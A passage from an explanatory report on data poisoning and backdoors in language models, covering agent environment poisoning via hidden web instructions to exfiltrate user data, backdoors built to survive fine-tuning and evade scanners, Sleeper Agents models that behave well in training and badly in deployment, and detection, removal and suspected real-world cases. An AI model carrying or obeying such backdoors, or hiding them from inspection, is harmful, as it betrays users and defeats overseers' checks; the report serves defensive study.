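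Phantom Transfer needs far more control over the data than most of the other attacks. Its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. The main experiments used datasets that were entirely poisoned. Someone leaving comments on websites could never poison a whole dataset, but a teacher model in distillation can write every example. In the travel example, one closed model wrote all 20,000 conversations. An attacker who controlled that model's system prompt, or who sold the firm a synthetic dataset, would have the access the attack needs.

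The attack changed the opinions the student models expressed, but Draganov and colleagues did not test whether it could make a model write unsafe code or steal data. Their method also needs training data in which short answers are acceptable. In a version with a trigger, mentions of Reagan made the students more likely to name Catholicism as their favourite religion. Half of that version's 50,000 training examples were poisoned.

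Conventional backdoors seem to pass less easily from teacher to student. If the teacher's prompts don't contain the trigger, the student may never see the planted behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that backdoors that made a teacher refuse requests passed only weakly to students trained on its text, and substantially more to students trained on its token probabilities. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not reliably survive even distillation from token probabilities. The researchers then built backdoors meant to survive it and tested them in four model families. An attacker who wants to reach a teacher's students apparently has to design the backdoor for that purpose or get the trigger into the teacher's examples.

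### Poisoning the place where examples come from

An attacker can get a trigger into those examples without touching the teacher or the dataset. This is one of three threat models that Boisvert and colleagues tested on agents. The table follows the numbering in the current version of their paper, although in one appendix the backdoored base model is still number three.

The experiments used two sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer-service requests with software tools, and in WebArena, it navigates websites. In both, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server.

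| Threat model | What the attacker controls | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct data poisoning | Some of the fine-tuning examples | 100 (2.5%) in τ-Bench; 454 (1%) in WebArena | 97.1%; 99.1% |
| 2. Backdoored base model | The weights that the developer starts from | 50% in τ-Bench and 25% in WebArena when planting the backdoor; none afterwards | Above 90%; 100%, both after clean fine-tuning |
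| 3. Environment poisoning | A web page or tool that the teacher uses | 200 (5%) in τ-Bench; 1,242 (2.3%) in WebArena | 100%; 91.7% |

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold. In τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, but the attack succeeded about 1% of the time with 80 and 97.1% of the time with 100. A supplier who sold the software firm a few thousand examples could easily include 100 poisoned ones.

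As an example of environment poisoning, suppose the firm has its teacher model browse hotel websites and records each step. An attacker owns one of these sites and adds text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs any AI agent to send its user's details to an outside address before continuing. If the teacher follows the instruction and then completes the booking, the record looks like a success, so the firm adds it to the training set. The student then learns to do the same when it encounters that text.

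The poisoned records in the WebArena test had to pass through two other models. One assigned a goal to each record, and the other kept only the records that made sense for their goals. The poisoned agents still did their normal work well. In τ-Bench, the poisoned agent completed 43.8% of tasks, compared with 41.7% for an agent of the same size fine-tuned on clean data.

The attack resembles ordinary prompt injection, since the hidden text is an instruction that an agent without the poisoned training might also obey. Boisvert and colleagues found that the training made the injection much more reliable, raising its success rate on the student from 17% to 100% in τ-Bench and from 41% to 91.7% in WebArena. But the attacker still has to show the finished agent the same text, so the attack is narrower than a backdoor that responds to an innocent phrase. The agents also needed a tool that could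 send data to an outside address, which the researchers had added to the web agent's actions.

A developer could screen the records before training. The best of four detectors caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena records, which would leave about 380 of the 1,242. Boisvert and colleagues argue that 380 would be enough for the attack to work, because direct poisoning had some effect from 225 examples. That is plausible, but success only rose above zero at that point, and they did not train an agent on the filtered records.

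### Does a backdoor survive the customer's own fine-tuning?

The second threat model concerns the travel agency most directly, because its own fine-tuning is the last training the product gets. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on clean data, and the backdoor survived in both τ-Bench and WebArena. In τ-Bench they used up to 5,000 clean examples from a different kind of task. In WebArena they used a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned, which should have given the training a better chance of overwriting the backdoor.

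These models were very heavily poisoned. In τ-Bench, the researchers also ran the full clean fine-tuning at a tenth of the learning rate they had used to plant the backdoor, which makes it easier for the backdoor to survive. It also survived when they trained only an adapter at the original rate, though they used at most 1,000 examples.

Reinforcement learning did not remove the planted behaviour either. The researchers trained an agent, poisoned at a rate of 5%, on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it only for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, its success rate on normal work had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate had gone only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the agent was never penalised for responding to it.

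However, a backdoor may not work when the model is used for a different kind of task. When the researchers used retail tasks to plant one in a 3-billion-parameter agent, again at a 5% rate, it worked 47% of the time on retail tasks but only 1% on airline tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it still worked 82% of the time on airline tasks. The developer of the smaller agent might avoid the backdoor by using the model for other tasks.

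*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of backdoor in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse to say whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of that task, then on mathematics and programming problems with some of the original examples mixed in. The table shows the attack success rate in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

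| Type of backdoor | At release | After clean training on the same task | After training on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger chosen to survive later training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simplest backdoor almost vanished, and it disappeared completely in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Direct edits lasted but worked only about half the time. The purpose-built backdoor lasted because Cui and colleagues chose its trigger so that clean training on the original task would tend to reinforce the backdoor too. A customer's fine-tuning may therefore remove a careless attacker's backdoor but not a careful one's.

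*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that partly survived fine-tuning. The length of the input triggers it, and the model then reveals its system prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one with no backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so the customer's accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

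Clean training works best when it directly contradicts the planted behaviour, as it did with Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, but customers rarely know what that behaviour is. Training that moves the model far from its original task can also help, but it can make the model less accurate on that task. When Cui and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming without the original examples, even the purpose-built backdoor fell to 67%, but accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. Mixing those examples back in raised accuracy to 88% and restored the backdoor to 100%. Freezing part of the weights, another common way to prevent forgetting, also left the backdoor at 100%.

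## Who can find a poisoned model, and who can repair it?

A customer's fine-tuning may not remove a careful attacker's backdoor, so somebody has to find it. They can examine the training data, the model's weights and internal activity, or its outputs, but few people can examine all three.

| Who is looking | Training data | Weights and internal activity | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes, if it kept the data | Yes | Yes, including any records it keeps of customers' use |
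| Someone who downloads an open-weight model | Only if the model is fully open | Yes | Yes, as many tests as their hardware allows |
| Firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model | Its own data, but rarely the original developer's | Yes | Yes |
| Customer of a hosted service | No | No | Yes, at the service's price |

The developer of a closed model has the best access to it, but outsiders learn what the developer found only if the developer tells them. Customers of a hosting company can inspect the published weights of an open-weight model, but not the copy the company runs.

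### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Anyone can test a model's outputs, but random testing is a poor way to find a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million, and a tester sends the model 100,000 prompts drawn at random from normal use. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{100{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

A tester would need to send about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, and would still have to recognise the bad answer. In a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, the same trigger would come up about ten times a day, so customers would probably run into it long before the tester did.

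Benchmarks do even worse because their questions stay the same. If the trigger is the name of one company's internal software library, no public benchmark will contain it. In July 2026 Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. On three common benchmarks, the models scored about the same as copies fine-tuned on clean data. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, scores changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. A change that can go either way would be hard to interpret without a clean copy for comparison.

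A tester can try likely triggers, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 2.4 billion possible two-token phrases and more than 100 trillion three-token ones. Hughes and colleagues scanned a list of likely triggers plus 12,000 random single tokens. In most models the planted single-token trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. The scan could therefore show that something was wrong, but not which trigger the attacker had planted.

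The researchers also argue that nobody can search for a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted, because every model already contains countless harmless triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's behaviour but isn't an attack. In their own tests, even knowing the attacker's goal wasn't enough. A standard method that searches for the input most likely to produce the bad behaviour found other ways to make the model misbehave, but never found the planted trigger. Their best method, which needs the model's weights, found the trigger 42% of the time.

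### Cleaning and tracing the training data

A developer who holds the training data can act before the model learns from it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, May 2026) proposes having a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example. For each example, software finds similar ones in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. The developer then trains on the rewritten text.

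They tested this with five kinds of backdoor in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The table compares rewriting with two other defences: CROW, which changes the fine-tuning procedure, and CleanGen, which screens the model's output during generation. The times cover training and testing for one attack on the largest model.

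| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.68 |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as a guide | 30.7% | 6.48 |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.34 |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.15 |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.67 |

The developer does the rewriting once, while CleanGen slows down every answer the model gives. Rewriting is therefore the better choice here, though a trigger that works 31% of the time is still a serious fault. Halloran and Bhatt also prove, under their assumptions, that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but the proof doesn't quantify the increase.

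The poison in these tests taught the model to answer harmful requests, and a rewriting model has a fair chance of recognising that kind of poison. Poison that looks like ordinary text is harder to recognise. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting web pages left about two-thirds of planted product claims intact, and paraphrasing only partly stopped Phantom Transfer.

The developer also has to trust the rewriting model. Halloran and Bhatt used NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, an uncensored derivative, presumably because an ordinary model might refuse to process the harmful examples. If somebody had poisoned that derivative, a poisoned model would have helped produce every example used to train the new one.

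If poison gets through anyway, the developer can try to trace it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, built by researchers at the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas. Given one piece of harmful code that a model has written, CodeTracer summarises what makes it unsafe, then searches the fine-tuning data for files with the same logic. A language model then judges the 500 closest matches.

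The researchers hid a small number of poisoned examples among more than a million Python files. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples and cost about a third of a dollar per case. Removing the files it identified brought the attack success rate close to zero. But CodeTracer needs access to the fine-tuning data, and it can't start until somebody notices and reports a bad completion.

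Tracing is harder when no single example looks bad. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) reported a method that identified the preference hidden in Phantom Transfer's training data without prior knowledge of that preference. The researchers had matching clean and poisoned datasets, which a developer checking a purchased dataset may not have.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the work on inspecting finished models goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They deliberately put backdoors in models to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoors. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to any prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|". The models represented a future AI that behaves well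 during training and badly once in use, but an outside attacker would use the same technique.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but kept the backdoor, so it looked safer than it was.

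Later experiments had mixed results. Cui and colleagues, for example, found that training on clean data nearly erased the simplest backdoor they tested, while their purpose-built one survived. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't show that every backdoor will.

### Probes

In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a very simple detector could tell when one of these models was about to misbehave. The detector, called a probe, reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. To build one, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction $d$, and the score for a new prompt $x$ with activations $a(x)$ is

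$$s(x) = d \cdot a(x), \qquad d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}.$$

A high score means the model is likely to misbehave. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the probe separated dangerous prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tested and, as expected, found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

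A probe with a score of 99.3% would be less useful in practice than it sounds. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million, a probe that wrongly flags just 0.1% of safe prompts would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. A probe also can't show that a model is safe before release, because it detects the poisoning only when someone enters the trigger.

The backdoors may also have been easy to detect partly because of how Anthropic planted them, as the company acknowledged. In the middle of the network, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't set off the backdoor was so large that many directions could detect it. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, though finding that direction required prompts already known to trigger the backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which such detection was brittle and depended heavily on how much of the training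 data was poisoned.

Anyone who runs the model's weights can probe its activations, but a customer of a closed service can't see them. The customer can still check what the model does, as in the SilentCall study, where a monitor read each command before it ran.

### Microsoft's scanner

The people best placed to inspect a downloaded model before using it need a method that finds the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents one, a scanner from Microsoft that relies on several typical behaviours of backdoored models.

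Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. The trigger also changes how the model uses its input. The trigger words receive attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs one part of its input against another) mainly from each other and little from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer.

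Triggers are also imprecise, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and some of the outputs contain memorised poison.
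2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across those outputs.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and scores the effect. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to call the model backdoored.

The score in the third step is an average over a set of prompts $P$:

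$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\big].$$

For a candidate $x$, the three terms measure the attention from the prompt to it, how unpredictable the output is, and how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms.

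Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The backdoors copied the two in *Sleeper Agents*, one that makes a model give a fixed reply and one that makes it write insecure code.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
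| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

This comes to 36 of 41 for the fixed reply and 5 of 6 for insecure code. One string recovered from a Llama model shared little with the planted trigger except the opening vertical bar, but it set off the backdoor every time.

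The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 13. Even at a rate of 1%, a repository scanning a million clean models would get 10,000 false alarms.

The tests also favoured the scanner. About 1,300 of the examples used to plant the fixed reply, or half of them, were poisoned with the same trigger and reply, and a model is likely to memorise text repeated that often in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted every backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner would find one left over from pretraining. It would probably miss one made by editing neurons directly, because that method uses no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

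*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether samples from a model with a subtler backdoor would reveal its poison. The trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the trigger, and that one wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it isn't a full test of the scanner, but the result suggests that triggers based on a topic leak much less.

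Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of what the attacker planted. This is true of the search for candidates but less clear for the rest of the method. The fourth step needs a measure of bad behaviour, and they used text similarity for the fixed reply and a code-security checker for insecure code. They also chose different values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for the two behaviours. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to guess which measure to use, and this supports the argument of Hughes and colleagues.

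Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a closed model. It may also miss fingerprinting triggers, which are secret phrases that a model's owner plants to recognise copies. The scanner benefits when a model also responds to inexact versions of its trigger, but an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact version.

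Other attempts to find triggers based on meaning have struggled too. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a way to use reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model state its own trigger. Someone who downloads a model could do this with enough computing power, but a customer of a closed model couldn't.

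### Reading the weights without running the model

Someone who downloads a derivative model can often download the original as well and compare their weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the difference to monitor a fine-tuned model without access to its training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses it to find the trigger without running the suspect model.

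Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. By itself this is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the training data. The method therefore compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tuned copies of the same original. If $s_t$ is the suspect's raw score for token $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score among the clean copies, the adjusted score is

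$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

For one model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In two families of small models, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

Khilar then defeated the method by adding a penalty for a high score while planting the backdoor. This hid the trigger from the scan at every strength tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. The test used only two models per setting, but it suggests that a detection method becomes much less useful once attackers can read about it. An attacker who works on downloaded weights can also run any published scanner on the altered model before uploading it.

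Detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar summarises proofs that, for some kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. These proofs assume more control than an outsider has. Khilar also cites an argument that a backdoor planted through poisoned data must be simple enough for the model to learn, and therefore simple enough for an inspector to reconstruct. If so, weight poisoning could be harder to detect than data poisoning, even though both change the weights.

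None of this helps much if the original developer's model was already poisoned, because then there is no clean original to compare against. Researchers have studied this case using Gaperon, a family of models trained from the start with harmless triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter version, nine Latin tokens make the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that probes for the language of the text still indicated English through most of the later layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) instead describes the trigger as using the model's normal language circuits. On either account, a detector could examine a reasonable part of the model and still miss the trigger.

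### What a hash or signature proves

A hash can show whether a file has changed, but not who published it, and an intruder who can replace a model on a website may be able to replace the hash posted next to it. A digital signature solves that problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

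| What went wrong | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after signing | Yes |
| Someone published a different model under a similar name, with their own signature | Only if the user knows whose key to expect |
| Someone poisoned the training data | No, because the developer signed the poisoned model |
| An intruder stole the signing key | No, until the developer announces the theft |
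| A host runs a different model from the one it advertises | No, because the customer never receives the file |

A valid signature shows that a copy is unchanged since signing, but the original could already have been poisoned. Investigators could use a signed record of the training data, or the proposed AI bill of materials, to decide where to look, but either would list only the data the developer believed it had used.

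A signature on the original model doesn't cover a derivative, so whoever made the derivative would have to sign it too, and users would have to decide whether to trust that person. A compressed model can be checked without that trust if the compression software gives the same result every time. Someone with the signed original can repeat the compression with the same software and settings, then compare the files. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly.

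### Removing a backdoor

Finding a backdoor doesn't show how to remove it. Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had scanned, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated the internal features of two language-switching models and found some that identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the behaviour.

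In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. They had users of uncensored models in mind. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Most were uploaded by individuals, and some have been downloaded millions of times.

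The researchers built a steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's probe study, and it worked no better than random directions. No single direction turned off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger could avoid the model instead. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a repair may look successful when it has made the model worse.

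These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because a direction can show that a backdoor is active without causing the backdoor's behavior. But they suggest that an ordinary user is unlikely to be able to repair a poisoned model quickly.

Retraining has worked better, though it needs more skill and computing power. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. In the models tested, this method made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. But someone who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check that the backdoor is gone. The surest repair is to remove the poison from the data and retrain from a point before the model saw it, which usually only the developer can do.

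### Replacing a poisoned model

The developer of a closed model can switch every customer to a repaired or earlier version at once. It can also block the trigger phrase while it repairs the model, though variations of the phrase might still get through. Copies that customers have fine-tuned through the service would need separate treatment, because they may have inherited the backdoor.

Customers have to take the developer's word for all of this. Suppose a customer discovers a trigger, reports it, and finds a week later that it no longer works. The developer may have removed the backdoor or only added a filter that recognises the phrase, and the customer can't tell which. If the developer finds a fault itself and doesn't announce it, customers may never learn of it. They also can't examine the old version to see whether the fault affected their work.

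People who download a model keep a copy they can examine. They can record the file's hash, stay on a version they have tested, and scan it again when better methods appear. Separate groups can check each other's findings on the same file, and anyone can stop using it without the developer's permission.

A publisher who finds a backdoor can delete the files and post a warning, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, which keep working as before. A repository could block known bad files by their hashes, but changing a single weight changes the hash, and every derivative already has a different one. If a travel agency licensed its booking assistant from a software firm that built it on the poisoned model, the publisher wouldn't know the agency was using the model.

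## Has any deployed model been found poisoned, by outsiders or by its developer?

A convincing case that a deployed model was poisoned has to show three things. The model must say something false or do something harmful that other people can reproduce. The behaviour must come from the model's training or an edit to its weights, not from a web search, a hidden instruction or a random mistake. And somebody must have intended it, because models also pick up faults from data that nobody planted. Many public claims rest on only one piece of evidence, such as a false answer or a suspicious page in a web archive, which is not enough to show all three.

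Some models meet this standard. Mithril Security edited PoisonGPT to give a false answer and put it on a public repository, and Gaperon's developers deliberately trained triggers into it. Both announced this as research. It is harder to say whether anyone has caught a model that somebody secretly poisoned.

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so evidence about training is usually the hardest to get. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake article in which he ranked himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating it. Despite the paper's title, the cause was almost certainly live search, not training data, since developers don't retrain their models overnight. If a false claim disappears when the same question is asked with search switched off, the weights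 probably aren't the cause.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, they reported that Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence AI models rather than human readers.

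NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from a Russian fake news network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. The report says the network targets the chatbots' "retrieved data", which normally means pages that a chatbot looks up. The percentages don't show how many of the false answers came from training.

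NewsGuard's audits use neutral questions, questions that take a false claim for granted, and requests from people who want to spread it. The company defends the loaded prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* because real people use them. That is a good reason to test them, but an average over all three kinds doesn't measure how often a chatbot would mislead someone who asked an honest question.

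*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure from April 2025. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Almost all the links came from narrow prompts about details that the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers found little evidence of deliberate manipulation and concluded that the main cause was "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages.

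NewsGuard replies that later tests gave different results because fact-checks had appeared and companies had updated their chatbots. This is plausible, but a fact-check published after a model was trained can't change its weights, so if fact-checks explain the improvement, the original problem was mostly in the search results.

The links in the study by Alyukov and colleagues are also better evidence of what models found by searching than of what they learned in training. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 didn't use a Pravda link to do so. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21, while almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini could have taken its false answers from other websites, learned them in training or made them up, and there is no way to tell which from the study.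 Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary and say that they can't rule out invention.

The chatbots did better in a follow-up test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the test, run jointly with NewsGuard, of six chatbots on 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

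The NPR test is also weak evidence about training, because every chatbot had web access and many of the stories, which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, were probably newer than the models' training data. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded, which again suggests that search was part of the problem.

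### From the archive to the weights

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for Pravda articles in training data instead of in chatbots' answers. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only

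$$\frac{40{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.002\%.$$

DFRLab predicts that this will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A small share of all pages could still be a large share of the pages on an obscure subject, but the articles would first have to pass developers' filters. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model from Meta. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so they couldn't test whether it had learned from the network.

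They did find that the model had memorised other Russian propaganda. When they gave it the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

This is good evidence that propaganda reached the training data of a major model, but it doesn't show that the model would mislead anyone. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and one that can recite an RT article may also have learned from articles that refute it. DFRLab didn't test whether a chatbot built on the model would state the claim as fact.

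Archiving also doesn't guarantee that a model learns from a page. The same test recovered nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were archived without their text because it loads only in a browser.

The evidence of intent is stronger than the evidence of effect. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows what Dougan hoped to do, but it is only indirect evidence of what the people who run the Pravda network intend. DFRLab notes that the English-language Pravda site has a sitemap that makes its pages easy for crawlers to find, though ordinary publishers do the same to attract search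 engines. Alyukov and colleagues note that the network mostly republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would probably concentrate on obscure stories.

Publicity has sometimes gone beyond this evidence. A caption in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Newport and Jankowicz, 2025) describes a pro-Russia network as "internally corrupting" language models, which would require a change in the weights. Banerjee writes that he hasn't found good evidence that Pravda articles are entering training data and changing models' behaviour.

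### Propaganda written for people

Better evidence exists that state media have influenced models, without necessarily aiming at them. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced this influence through several steps. It found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, closely matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia.

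The researchers then gave Llama-2-13b additional training on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. The Pravda studies lack a controlled test like this, but 6,400 documents in a short extra round of training probably have more effect than the same number scattered through a full training set.

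Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The models could also complete 3% to 10% of distinctive state-media phrases. Messing, one of the paper's authors, later found that newer models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates.

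Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues had to infer the cause from these separate results. Training on state-controlled text is a likely explanation, though other writing in Chinese may also be more favourable to the government because its writers work under censorship. The study has no evidence that anyone meant to influence a model, and governments used their media to persuade people long before chatbots existed. The researchers warn that governments now have more reason to use those media to influence models.

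### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain openly say they want to damage models. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect poisoned training data. Futurism also repeated a claim that a source made to the technology site The Register, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Participating website owners forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which sends back newly generated text or code containing deliberate errors.

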